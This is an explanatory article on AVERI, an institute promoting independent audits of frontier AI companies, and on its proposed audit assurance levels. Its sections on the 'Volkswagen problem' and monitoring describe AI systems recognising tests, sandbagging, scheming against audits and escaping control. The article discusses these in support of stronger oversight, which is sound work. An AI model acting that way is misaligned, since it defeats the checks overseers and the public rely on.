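# The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and its plan for independent audits of frontier AI companies

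## What AVERI is and why it was founded

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is a US nonprofit think tank that wants independent auditors to check safety and security at every company building the most capable artificial intelligence. Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, cofounded it in 2025 and announced it on 15 January 2026. Its mission, according to its home page, is "making third-party auditing of frontier AI effective and universal."

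AVERI works out what a good audit would involve and tries to get companies, their customers and governments to want one. It does not sell audits, and accounts of its launch differ a little on whether it would conduct any. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune, in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, that the institute had no interest in conducting audits itself. Brundage wrote in *The Launch of AVERI*, the announcement on his own blog, that AVERI was "not trying to be the auditors exactly" and mentioned plans for pilots. Brundage's account has held up better, because by autumn 2026 a company profile, Built In Vancouver's *AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI)*, described research jobs that might involve pilot audits at frontier companies.

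### The terms

AVERI takes its vocabulary from *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), a 48-author paper published with its launch. The paper defines an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, and uses the evidence to tell others whether the claims are accurate or whether the organisation meets a standard. Assurance is the degree of confidence that the audit's conclusion justifies. An auditor who has read only the company's own summary can offer little assurance, but inspecting the systems and questioning the staff allows for more. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four grades of assurance.

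Auditors do two kinds of work. Verification means checking whether a specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used to train a model. Evaluation means measuring or analysing the properties of an AI system or the organisation that runs it. If a company says a filter blocks questions about making biological weapons, confirming that the filter exists and is switched on would be verification, and measuring how often people get past it would be evaluation.

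Frontier AI means general-purpose systems no more than about a year behind the best available, judged on a broad set of capability tests. A system can leave the category without changing, because better ones appear. Brundage and colleagues define the category by capability rather than spending or computing power because they think capability tracks risk more directly. A frontier AI developer is a company that trains such systems or significantly extends what they can do. The proposal does not cover a firm that builds a customer-service assistant on someone else's model, and much of it does not fit models that anyone can download.

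A frontier AI audit is done by a third party that is independent of both the developer and the people who rely on the result. The auditor uses non-public information to verify the developer's safety and security claims and to evaluate its systems and practices against standards. As of December 2025, according to the paper, no one was yet doing audits that fully met this definition.

### Brundage's route from OpenAI

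Brundage trained in political science, then took a doctorate at Arizona State University on the social dimensions of science and technology. Before joining OpenAI, he worked at the US Department of Energy's research agency ARPA-E and at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, according to *Miles Brundage*, a biography from the Institute for Progress, a think tank where he is a fellow. According to the same biography, a team he managed developed OpenAI's expert red teaming programme, in which specialists attack a system to find its flaws. He was at OpenAI from 2018 through 2024, according to his personal page. His last post there was senior adviser for readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities in all areas.

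Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024. *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* gives three reasons. First, he lacked time for research he thought important, and the company's limits on what he could publish had become too much for him. Second, he wanted to be less biased and to be seen as less biased. He wrote that "people are right to question policy ideas coming from industry" because of the money involved. Third, he had already told OpenAI's executives and board most of what he had to say about the company's preparations for AGI. He thought that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for it, and that the world wasn't ready either. OpenAI moved the members of his team to other groups. The parting was fairly friendly, and he still thought most people who could work at OpenAI should.

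Brundage said he would start or join a nonprofit and listed six research interests, from the economics of automation to the control of computing hardware. He did not yet plan to focus on auditing, but the idea behind AVERI appears under one of these interests, the regulation of frontier AI. There he wrote that he wanted to understand how companies could credibly demonstrate safety while protecting valuable and potentially dangerous intellectual property. He said this mattered because companies assume their rivals will cut corners and cannot find out whether they do, which gives them a reason to cut corners themselves.

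### The 2020 report

That argument was already several years old. In April 2019, experts from universities, AI companies and civil society met in San Francisco to discuss trust in AI development. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a 59-author report by Brundage, Avin and colleagues, followed in 2020. By then, more than 80 AI organisations had published ethical principles, but these were not binding, and outsiders usually could not tell whether a company was following them. The report called on developers to make verifiable claims instead, meaning statements specific enough that evidence could show whether they are true or false. A promise to follow a particular data-handling protocol can meet that test, but a promise to act in society's interest is usually too vague.

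The report's ten recommendations fall into three groups:

| Group | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Institutions | Third-party audits; red team exercises; bounties for people who find bias or safety flaws; sharing of information about incidents |
| Software | Audit trails that record how a system came about and what it did; research into how models work internally; machine learning methods that protect private data |
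| Hardware | Security features in AI chips; precise measurement of computing power; computing resources for academics, so that they can test companies' claims |

Some of these were meant to provide information for the audits. An auditor who knows how much computing power a company has, and how much it reported using on the project under review, can notice a gap and ask what the rest was used for.

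In 2020, Brundage and colleagues were tentative about auditing. They wrote that developers have good reasons to guard trade secrets, personal data and systems that others could misuse, but that the same reasons can tempt a company to evade scrutiny. An outside auditor with privileged and secured access could overcome this problem. They listed four possible arrangements: an independent body with government-backed power to punish, auditing wholly inside government, auditing by private expert organisations, and internal auditing with some results published afterwards. They did not choose one, and recommended only that a coalition set up a task force to study the options. Techniques for auditing AI did not exist, and somebody would have to pay for the work. They also sketched a "regulatory market", in which a government sets the outcome it wants and private bodies compete to design the oversight.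 They were firm that private auditing should complement government regulation and never replace it.

AI companies may cut corners on safety because they can't see how careful their rivals are. Suppose a company would spend three more months on safety tests if its competitors did the same. If it guesses that they will skip the tests, it skips them too, because waiting would lose it customers and the less careful product would reach the public anyway. "Toward Trustworthy AI Development" (2020) warned that unverifiable claims could worsen such a "race to the bottom", and it included an appendix on the military version. Arms control has no outside enforcer, and a state that suspects others of cheating has a reason to cheat first, which is why some treaties include inspections. According to the appendix, inspections only make violations visible, and other states still have to act on them. The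 same limit applies to audits of AI companies. A developer can learn from audits that its rivals are behaving well, which removes one motive for cutting corners, but cutting them would still be profitable.

AVERI kept the central idea of the 2020 report, that outsiders should see confidential material under secure conditions, report on whether claims are true, and work alongside regulation. Six of Brundage's 2020 coauthors, among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also worked on the 2026 paper. The earlier report gave fairness and privacy as much prominence as safety and security, and it covered self-driving cars, medical systems and search engines. The newer paper is only about frontier developers, and it discusses privacy mainly as a part of information security. It adds a choice among the four arrangements (private auditors under public supervision), a scale for grading how far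 to trust a result, and a requirement that auditors look at the whole company, since a badly run organisation can still have a model that passes its tests. AVERI also has paid staff to work on the problem, which the task force proposed in 2020 would have had to provide.

### The argument for outside audits

The case for independent audits starts from Brundage's view that AI companies "kind of write their own rules," as he said in the interview with Kahn. He added that nobody was forcing them to work with outside experts. That was truer of the United States than of the European Union, whose code of practice for general-purpose AI already called for developers of the riskiest models to give external evaluators free access.

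Brundage and colleagues see two weaknesses in self-assessment. The first is that developers may not understand all the risks of what they build, and a close-knit team may talk itself out of its doubts. The second is a conflict of interest, because the company that decides whether a system is safe enough loses money if the answer is no, and safety staff can come under pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early. As evidence that outsiders help, Brundage and colleagues cite the British and American government institutes that test models before release, which found safety problems that developers then addressed. This is decent evidence that outside testers find problems, but weaker evidence that the companies would have missed them, since nobody compared the results with what the companies would have found on their own.

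The paper argues that companies should publish more than they do, but that publication will never be enough for the public to check them, and will become less adequate with time. A company may use its most dangerous system only in-house, where the public can't test it. Details of safeguards, or of how a model might help somebody make a weapon, are useful to the people the safeguards exist to stop. Systems that combine several models reveal less in their final output about how they produced it, and more capable systems may deceive their testers or deliberately do badly on a test. Much of the material also takes an expert to interpret. The paper therefore proposes letting a few qualified people see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

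This solves the confidentiality problem, but readers who could not check the company's evidence cannot check the auditor's evidence either. They have to trust the auditor instead of the company, which is an improvement only if the auditor is competent and has no stake in the conclusion.

The case for auditing AI companies also draws on precedent. Financial auditors, security testers and product laboratories routinely handle sensitive information and issue judgments that strangers rely on. In many industries, such oversight came late. The United States made approval of new drugs compulsory only after a poisonous medicine, elixir sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 people in 1937, and tightened the rules again after the thalidomide tragedy of 1957 to 1961. Aviation standards rose sharply after a collision over the Grand Canyon in 1956. Brundage says he hopes to have auditing in place for AI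 before anything comparable happens.

The history only partly supports the slogan. Brundage and colleagues cite the Air Commerce Act of 1926, which leaders of the young aviation industry wanted because they thought aeroplanes would not reach their commercial potential without federal safety standards. AVERI would most like to repeat this precedent, because its second argument for audits, alongside safety, is that hospitals, banks and governments will adopt AI more readily if someone independent has vouched for it. The drug precedent fits less well. The drug deaths led to government approval before sale, which Brundage says will "rarely if ever be the right approach for AI". The disasters show that societies end up demanding outside scrutiny, but not that private auditors are the right people to provide it.

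The paper argues that private bodies should do the audits because governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists and adapt slowly, while frontier AI changes fast. Private audits also avoid concentrating power over AI in the state. But the paper also rejects a purely private system, since auditors without supervision could drift into what it calls compliance theatre. Governments would set minimum requirements for auditors and punish negligent ones, much as they do in accounting. The paper acknowledges that accounting is an imperfect model, since Enron and Wirecard collapsed even though they had professional auditors.

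AVERI's mission calls for audits to be "universal" because competition can reward AI companies for spending less on safety. Careful developers pay for thorough safety work, while careless ones can make the same claims for less, and customers cannot tell them apart without audits. But if only the careful companies volunteer to be audited, they take on another cost that their rivals avoid, and the public remains exposed to the least careful company in the industry.

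### Does it hold if AI is a "normal technology"?

People disagree sharply about how dangerous AI will become, but Brundage maintains that it should be audited either way. If AI is a normal technology, comparable to electricity or the internet, he argues that it should be treated as they were. Whole industries grew up to make electrical goods safe and protect credit card numbers from thieves, and nobody had to believe the world might end to start them. If AI is more dangerous than that, he considers it "insane" to give it less scrutiny than a household appliance. He gave Kahn the example of a vacuum cleaner, whose battery an independent laboratory has tested for fire risk.

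The argument supports independent checks in general. Ordinary failures, such as an AI agent deleting a user's files or inventing a legal case, are reason enough to want someone other than the seller to check the product. But the argument gives less support to AVERI's specific proposal. A laboratory that tests a battery works to a settled standard for a known hazard, and it does not need to interview the manufacturer's staff or read its board papers. Someone who expects AI to remain a normal technology might reasonably ask only for product tests of that kind and checks on the hospital or bank that uses the system.

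AVERI's side can answer part of this by pointing out that a check on the hospital's use of a model is only as good as what the hospital knows about the model, so somebody has to examine the developer. Whole-company audits are also normal in finance. Still, the most demanding and expensive audits, which aim to rule out deliberate deception by the company, make sense mainly to people who expect the stakes to rise a lot. Brundage and colleagues more or less concede this when they write that those who expect faster progress in AI should want faster improvement in outside assessment. People who disagree about the danger can agree that audits should exist but still disagree about nearly everything that determines their cost.

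Brundage also tried to quantify the gap in third-party scrutiny between AI and other technologies. He asked several AI systems to devise ways of scoring that scrutiny and to estimate how the scores had changed over time, whether particular accidents had caused the changes, and how many people the worst accident had killed at each point. He concluded that AI gets far less scrutiny than technologies that could kill far fewer people in a single incident. He also concluded that scrutiny tends either to jump by several points on a ten-point scale after a deadly accident or to rise slowly over decades, and that scrutiny of AI has risen quickly, from roughly none a decade ago to some today.

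Brundage called these findings fairly robust to the choice of measure, but in the same post told readers not to take the details too seriously. The caution is better justified than the claim of robustness, because AI systems produced both the scoring methods and the estimates. Different versions may agree only because the models had learned similar histories. The top of the scale also requires government approval before deployment, which Brundage does not want for AI, so he does not want to close part of the measured gap. The exercise illustrates the argument but adds very little evidence for it. The case studies of other industries in the 2026 paper provide stronger evidence.

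### Staff, money and independence

At launch AVERI had seven staff: executive director Brundage, Sean McGregor, Carly Tryens, George Balston, Grace Werner, A. Feder Cooper and Stone Addington. Brundage named Max Henderson and Mike McCormick as the "other" members of the board, which implies that he sits on it too. The advisers were Dean Ball, David Duvenaud, Bri Treece, José Hernández-Orallo and Gillian Hadfield, a coauthor of the 2020 report. Patricia Paskov, who contributed to the 2026 paper from Oxford, has since become director of standards, according to *Patricia Paskov (Trish)*, her profile from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

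AVERI had raised $7.5 million by January 2026, towards a target of $13 million that would fund 14 staff for two years. That comes to about $464,000 per person per year, including all costs. The figure is high partly because AVERI has to compete for staff with the companies it wants audited, since people who can audit AI companies can also work for them. *Security Research Engineer*, a September 2026 job advert on Built In Vancouver, offers between $220,000 and $330,000. Built In Vancouver's company profile put the headcount at 14 that autumn, the number in the original budget.

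AVERI's named donors are Halcyon Futures, Fathom, Coefficient Giving, the Good Forever Foundation, Sympatico Ventures, the AI Underwriting Company, Craig Falls and Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator. Current and former employees of frontier AI companies, none of them executives, have also donated. Brundage told Kahn that these employees "know where the bodies are buried" and would like more accountability.

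AVERI campaigns for independent auditors, which invites questions about its own independence, and Brundage anticipated them. When he left OpenAI, the company offered to support his next venture with funding, early access to models and API credits, which pay for the use of a company's models through its programming interface. It also promised not to review his publications. Brundage held off deciding because accepting might compromise his independence or the appearance of it. AVERI eventually decided to accept credits from frontier developers but no cash, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026), a summary of an interview from that January. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab had all offered credits by the launch. Credits are a smaller favour than cash, and research on these models is hard without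 them, but they still have value and a company could withdraw them.

Brundage's other safeguard is that no donor provides a majority of the funding. This is a weak limit, because one donor could have given $3.7 million of the $7.5 million without providing a majority.

Of AVERI's donors, the AI Underwriting Company has the clearest commercial interest in audits. It insures AI risks and writes standards for doing so, and Brundage told Kahn that it gave money because audits would help check compliance with those standards. Two of its staff, Cristian Trout and Rajiv Dattani, coauthored the 2026 paper, which recommends measures to bring insurers into AI and cites the company's own underwriting standard as an example of how audits could affect the terms of cover. The paper also lists Treece, the adviser, as an author under Fathom, another donor. These ties are public, and an insurer that has to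 pay for accidents has a reason to want audits that find problems, but also to want audits to become a condition of doing business, whether or not they are the best use of the money.

In the paper, Brundage and colleagues ask auditors to disclose their financial relationships and observe cooling-off periods when they move between industry and auditing. Those rules would apply only loosely to AVERI, which is mostly not an auditor. However, its pilots bring it closer to that role, and a bias in the standards it helps to write could spread to every audit that uses them. AVERI's launch announcement partly meets the disclosure rule. It names the institutions and larger private backers but gives no amounts, and it leaves the donors who work at AI companies anonymous.

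## What an AVERI-style audit would examine, and how sure it could be

*Frontier AI Auditing* describes AVERI's proposed audit in enough detail to follow as a procedure. The auditor decides which risks to look for, examines the whole company rather than one product, and states how far readers can rely on the result.

The paper's 48 authors include independent researchers and staff of 27 organisations, among them universities, think tanks, an insurer and several groups that already test AI models. Only Brundage, the corresponding author, takes responsibility for the whole paper. According to a note on the first page, the other authors do not necessarily endorse every claim, and their employers do not necessarily endorse any. The number of authors is good evidence that specialists take the idea seriously, but the authors may not all agree on the grades of assurance or what those grades would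 cost.

### Four kinds of risk

An AVERI-style audit would cover four kinds of harm that can be traced to what an AI company did or failed to do. The first is misuse, where people deliberately use a system to do damage, such as attacking computer networks, developing weapons or committing fraud. The second is unintended behaviour, where a system does something neither its developer nor its user wanted, such as permanently deleting important files or escaping human control. The third is a failure of information security, where models, research or customers' data are stolen or sabotaged. The fourth is emergent social phenomena, which are harms that arise from people's interactions with a system, such as emotional dependence, psychosis or self-harm.

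For each kind of risk, the auditor checks the company's claims and compares its conduct with its own policies, the law and good industry practice. These standards cover some risks better than others. Brundage and colleagues compared leading developers' policies, two state laws on frontier AI (California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act) and the EU's code of practice. All of them fully cover information security, but the state laws leave out emergent social harms, which the EU code and the companies' policies cover only in part. An auditor could describe how a company treats users who become dependent on its chatbot, but would have little basis for judging that treatment.

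To check their list, Brundage and colleagues went through the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a catalogue of harms involving AI. The four categories covered every incident except those that did not involve frontier AI, such as ones with Waymo's self-driving cars, and those that did little harm, such as made-up citations in a book on machine learning. This is a reasonable test for ordinary failures, but past incidents can't show whether the list covers harms that have not happened yet. Brundage and colleagues also deliberately left out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI, since these are hard to attribute to any one company.

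### Why the audit covers the whole company

Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for a wrong conclusion about the whole that comes from examining only a part. For example, an auditor could assess one model correctly and still be wrong about the company that built it. They describe four ways to make this error, which an invented company can illustrate. The company runs a public chatbot with strong safeguards. Its engineers also use a more capable, unreleased model that can edit the company's own code. A large customer has a version of the chatbot with fewer safeguards.

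Portfolio blindness means examining the most visible or best-behaved system and treating it as typical. An auditor who tested only the chatbot could write an accurate and favourable report without learning anything about the internal model, which may be the company's most dangerous system.

Configuration drift happens when the settings around a model change after testing or never matched the ones tested. A chatbot's behaviour depends on its standing instructions, its filters, its memory and the tools it can use. If the company lets the chatbot run programs the week after the audit, the risk changes even though the model hasn't.

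Parts that are safe on their own can also be unsafe when combined. The chatbot may refuse a harmful request in an ordinary conversation, yet help with the same project once the customer connects it to software that splits a long task into small steps. Conversely, strong controls can keep a model with worrying tendencies fairly safe. Testing the model alone would mislead the auditor in both cases.

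The remaining error, boundary mismatch, concerns security. The company may protect its public service well but leave the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, on a poorly guarded server. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the filters the auditor checked. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier companies have had research secrets stolen.

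To avoid these errors, the lead auditor would examine models and systems, computing hardware, and governance together. Hardware matters partly because, if the invented company cannot explain what a large share of its chips did last month, either its records are poor or it has a model it hasn't mentioned. Governance covers who approves a release, how the company handles incidents and whether staff feel pressure to cut corners. Examining governance also helps the auditor decide how far to believe the company's documents, since that depends on who wrote them and what they stood to gain.

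The four errors are a strong reason not to rely on model tests alone, but the paper offers no method for combining an audit's findings. An auditor who finds good filters, incomplete hardware records and a rushed release process still has to reach an overall view of the company. Brundage and colleagues hope that researchers will develop an organisation-wide version of the safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Until they do, much will depend on the lead auditor's judgment.

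### Four levels of assurance

Few audits could examine all of this in depth, so the paper defines four grades of assurance, called AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The grade describes how sure the auditor is, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could in principle conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible.

The levels differ largely in how much access the auditor has. With black-box access, an auditor can send requests to a system and see only its responses. Gray-box access also shows some of the system's internal workings, and white-box access shows all of them.

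| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years for the lead auditor | Continuous |
| Access to systems | Black-box access to several versions of one system, plus its written reasoning; power to switch filters off | Gray-box access to key systems; samples of training logs; records of computing use | White-box access to all models; training data; detailed logs | The same, plus tamper-evident records across the company's infrastructure |
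| Access to the organisation | Written statements; organisation chart; a few interviews | Safety cases; records of decisions and incidents; interviews across departments | Any process, decision or relevant employee; internal messages about safety | Full access for several separate teams; inspections at short notice |
| Methods | Private tests for dangerous abilities; limited red teaming | Repeats of some company tests; extensive red teaming; checks that the tested model is the one in use | Automated monitoring; research into the models' inner workings; review of major decisions as they happen | Checks on the chips themselves; surprise inspections; rewards for whistleblowers; attempts to fool the monitoring |
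| Can detect | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; breaches of policy in the areas examined | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |
| Cannot detect | Abilities that take skill to bring out; practice that differs from the documents; undisclosed systems; intentional concealment | Problems outside the sample; hidden systems; sophisticated fraud | Sabotaged monitoring; collusion among several parties; compromised chip supplies | Entirely new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |
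| Who audits | One organisation or a small team | Accredited organisations, with specialist subcontractors | Several accredited auditors, paid by someone other than the company | Accredited lead auditors and specialists, probably with government involvement |
| Estimated cost | $300,000–600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| Readiness, as forecast in January 2026 | Now | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027 | Possibly late 2027 |

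Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. For example, a company might count as leading if, within the past year, it produced a system no more than three months behind the best. They do not settle which companies should meet higher levels, or when.

They describe the costs as loose estimates with very high uncertainty. As a rough comparison, at AVERI's own budgeted cost per employee, the price of an AAL-1 audit would pay for roughly one person's work for a year, and $1 million, the low end of the AAL-2 estimate, would pay for a little over two. That is not much for repeating a company's tests, attacking its systems, reading its records and interviewing its staff, so an AAL-2 audit may cost well over $1 million. Automation could lower the price, but auditors may need to spend more on computing power as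 the systems become more dangerous.

The readiness dates describe when auditors might have the methods, not whether any company would agree to use them. AAL-2 depended on better ways to protect companies' secrets and on more standardised methods. It also requires accredited auditors, and in January 2026 an accreditation scheme was still only one of the paper's recommendations. The dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 assume that large investments begin soon. Brundage and colleagues call AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible with the technology of early 2026, so being ready for both by the end of 2027 would require fast progress.

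A single grade also covers parts of an audit that may reach different levels. Suppose an auditor spends six months interviewing staff and reading board papers but gets only black-box access to the models. The governance work would look like AAL-2 and the model work like AAL-1. Grading the whole audit AAL-1 would understate what the auditor learned about the organisation, but AAL-2 would mislead readers about how closely the models were examined. The paper asks auditors to publish the scope and limits of their work along with the grade. This helps, but customers in a hurry may read only the grade.

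### The invented company at each level

An AAL-1 auditor spends three weeks on the public chatbot. The auditor will probably find out if the chatbot gives working instructions for a nerve agent in response to a standard test prompt, or if a promised filter doesn't work. The audit doesn't cover the internal model or the customer's version. The report may be favourable and accurate, but reading it as a verdict on the whole company would be the mistake of portfolio blindness.

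At AAL-2, the auditor stays for months, reads records of computing use and talks to engineers. If the company is merely careless, the auditor will very likely find the internal model. The auditor may also discover that staff skipped the usual release checklist for the customer's version, if that release is in the sample. But if managers have removed the internal model from the records and told staff not to mention it, an AAL-2 audit could easily miss it.

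That kind of concealment gets much harder at AAL-3. Training a large model takes a lot of computing power, and the auditor can compare the company's chips with their recorded uses and ask about any gap. The audit would cover the customer's version even if nobody thought to ask about it. When the company decided to let the internal model edit its code, the auditor would see that decision at the time. The company could still hide a training run if it had tampered with the monitoring so that the run showed up as routine work.

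AAL-4 is for a company that might do that. The chips would supply signed evidence of what they are and how they are set up, separate teams would check one another's findings, and specialists would try to fool the monitoring before the company could. The audit should catch even a small job, such as a short round of extra training to strip the safeguards from the customer's version. Brundage and colleagues had to look beyond auditing and borrow from arms control for this level, because they think something like AAL-4 may one day be needed to check an agreement between the United States and China.

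So for an honest but sloppy company, most of the benefit comes from moving from AAL-1 to AAL-2. For a dishonest one, AAL-2 may achieve little, and the important step is to AAL-3.

All of this depends on the paper's predictions, not measurements, of what each level would catch. Brundage and colleagues call the levels preliminary sketches. One test they suggest is to have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access and see whether the conclusions match. Planting known faults in a system and counting how many the auditors find would be a more direct test, since two auditors can agree and both be wrong.

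### What the floor leaves on trust

AVERI argues against self-assessment and single-system tests, yet at AAL-1, the recommended minimum, an auditor looks at one system and takes the company's statements largely at face value. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AAL-1 risks several kinds of abstraction error and that such work would not qualify as an audit under some other professions' standards. In their glossary, AAL-2 corresponds to "reasonable assurance", the standard that financial auditors normally work to. The proposed minimum for frontier AI is therefore lower than what shareholders expect for a company's accounts.

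Starting with AAL-1 is still reasonable. It is feasible and comparatively cheap, and many failures are honest mistakes that a competent outsider could spot. It also makes the company put its claims to an outsider in writing, which makes a lie easier to prove later. But the public tends to hear the word "audit" as a promise that nothing is wrong. Financial auditors have struggled with this misunderstanding for decades, even though they offer more assurance than AAL-1 does.

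### The Volkswagen problem

The weakness of the lower levels matters more if anyone is trying to cheat. In *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage*, an April podcast episode from the legal publication Lawfare, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed the "Volkswagen problem" of how to make safety evaluations proof against deception. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and changed the engine's settings. The Environmental Law Institute's *When Cars Lie* explains that this was fairly easy because the test procedures were well known, and that such cheating can go unnoticed for years.

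An AI company could do something similar by recognising an auditor's account and sending its requests to a more cautious model. At AAL-2, the auditor checks that the model under test is the one customers use, which should expose a simple swap. A check like that would not have caught Volkswagen, whose cars ran the same software in the laboratory and on the road. The software detected test conditions and changed its behaviour. Catching this in an AI system requires either understanding how the system decides what to do or observing it when it can't detect that it is being checked. AAL-2 helps somewhat, through private tests and some access to the model's internals. AAL-3 would help much more, through white-box access and constant monitoring.

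The model itself might also cheat by doing badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. An honest developer would then be as deceived as the auditor. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought it would be at least a few months before AI systems could scheme in very sophisticated ways to undermine an audit. That minimum has now passed, but even the optimistic dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 are still in the future.

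Ruling out deception is hard because the auditor has to show that nothing important is missing, which Brundage and colleagues call the completeness problem. An employee can switch off a safety feature in a moment or carry a model out of the building on a USB stick, and neither leaves much of a trace. Some proposed remedies are existing practices, such as rewarding whistleblowers or having auditors work inside the company full-time, as American supervisors do at the biggest banks and at nuclear plants. Others need new technology. Compute accounting would track what a company's chips have done, to limit how large a secret model could be. Zero-knowledge proofs would let a company prove a statement about its private data without revealing the data, but they still take too much computing power to be practical at scale.

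Researchers are working on these tools. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a recap by the research group FAR.AI, more than 100 researchers and engineers met that May to discuss how outsiders could gather trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access. That is encouraging for AAL-3 and AAL-4, but discussing the problem is still far from having a method that works across a frontier company's data centres.

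### When a conclusion expires

Even a correct conclusion can go out of date within days. Krywko reports in the Scientific American article *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Brundage and colleagues want each audit to state the conditions it depends on, such as the model's version, its safety settings and how customers reach it. If one of these changes significantly, they want the certificate to carry a warning or drop to a lower grade automatically until the auditor has looked again. For example, if the invented company let its chatbot run programs, a certificate that assumed it could not would get a warning or a lower grade that day, even if no one had been harmed.

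Different parts of the company need different audit timetables. Governance and safety culture change slowly, so a thorough review once or twice a year may be enough. A big training run, a new release or a serious incident would trigger a separate review. Settings and day-to-day behaviour change too fast for these reviews, so software would have to monitor them continuously.

Information security and aviation already have certificates that depend on conditions staying the same, but AI systems change more often, and sometimes so gradually that no single update looks important. Financial auditors have thresholds for which errors are big enough to matter, but there is no agreement yet on how big a change in an AI system should reopen an audit. If the threshold is too strict, certificates would be under review so often that customers would learn to ignore them, but if it is too loose, small updates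 could add up to a system that no auditor has examined.

Under the paper's proposal, companies should tell auditors about changes in advance, and AAL-2 adds some monitoring to check that they do. AAL-1 has no such monitoring, so if a company doesn't report an update, its customers could go on relying on an audit of the old version.

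## Carrying out an audit: access, independence and cost

In December 2025, most outsiders who tested frontier AI had no more access than an ordinary customer, according to Brundage and colleagues. A few had more, under private contracts that let the developer influence when they worked and what they published. AVERI's plan is for companies to open their records and unreleased models to auditors they don't control. Some companies began to do part of this in 2026.

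### The "bronze standard"

AVERI is a founding member of the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of outside evaluators, and some AVERI staff helped write the forum's first standard, AEF-1. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that studies AI systems, lists AVERI's Sean McGregor as a speaker in *AI Evaluator Forum*, its invitation to the coalition's launch in San Diego. Another speaker came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

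As Brundage and colleagues describe it, AEF-1 gives a lot of weight to independence. An evaluator's pay cannot depend on the result, and the evaluator must disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the company. Evaluators also choose their own methods, including what to measure and what would count as a failure, so a company can't hire them just to confirm the tests it has picked.

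Brundage calls AEF-1 an early "bronze standard" because he thinks frontier audits need a more ambitious and detailed standard. A "gold standard" would settle practical questions, such as when a company should tell auditors how it trained a model and whether that conversation has to happen in the company's offices. Until somebody settles them, an honest evaluator that is free to choose its methods could still get very little information from the company.

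### BenchRisk and the pilots

Companies often support their safety claims with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks for scoring models. An auditor has to decide how far to trust these benchmarks. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) introduced BenchRisk, a method for estimating how likely a benchmark is to mislead the people who rely on it. McGregor is the only one of the paper's 11 authors from AVERI.

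They read the public documentation of 26 popular benchmarks and listed 57 ways a benchmark could mislead its users and 196 precautions against them. Each kind of failure has a severity between 0 and 1. Its likelihood starts at 1, the worst case, and its risk is the severity multiplied by the likelihood. A benchmark earns points for the risk its precautions remove.

For example, a benchmark becomes less informative if developers can run it as often as they like. McGregor and colleagues give this failure a severity of 0.8, so the risk starts at 0.8. Refusing to run the test on demand cuts the likelihood to 0.3, which lowers the risk to 0.24 and adds 0.56 points to the benchmark's score. AILuminate, a safety benchmark, has this precaution, while WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, lacks it and gets no points. Each further precaution reduces the remaining likelihood, so two that each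 halve it would leave a quarter.

BenchRisk converts the points into scores from 0 to 100 for five qualities: comprehensiveness, intelligibility, consistency, correctness and longevity (how long the benchmark stays useful). All 26 benchmarks had significant risks in at least one of these. Longevity scores were especially low, at 28 or less for 24 of the 26. Academics usually publish their test questions so that others can repeat the work, but developers can then train on them. An auditor who relies on a well-known public benchmark may be measuring how well the model has memorized it.

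The scores need some caution. At least one BenchRisk author had helped to make AILuminate, the benchmark that scored highest. When five BenchRisk authors separately scored another benchmark, all five agreed on only 117 of the 196 precautions. McGregor and colleagues also compared the longevity scores with how quickly models had caught up with humans on seven benchmarks, but said the sample was far too small to draw conclusions. BenchRisk is a useful checklist, but there isn't yet much evidence that a high score prevents bad decisions.

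BenchRisk also relies on self-assessment. McGregor and colleagues want benchmark makers to score their own work in future, without having to supply evidence, because the makers know it best. This is awkward for AVERI, which objects to AI companies assessing themselves. Brundage suggests that an auditor with inside access apply BenchRisk to a company's private tests, which would avoid this problem. The auditor could then report on the quality of the tests without publishing the questions.

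AVERI planned to try out tools like this in pilot audits. Brundage said that AVERI was not trying to be an auditor, and he reconciled this with the pilots by saying that the goal was "to go from 0 to 1 rather than 1 to 100." AVERI would help with the first few audits, to show that they can be done and to learn what they need, and other organisations would do the routine work. This is consistent with not being an auditor as long as there are only a few pilots. His announcement did not name a company that had agreed to take part.

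### Letting auditors in

A company that admits auditors risks losing trade secrets, or even its model weights. Brundage and colleagues borrow several protections from mergers, where a buyer often needs to see a rival's confidential records before the sale. The buyer's advisers may read them in a "clean room", a closed physical or digital space. A "clean team" can see the records but takes no part in decisions where knowing their contents would create a conflict of interest.

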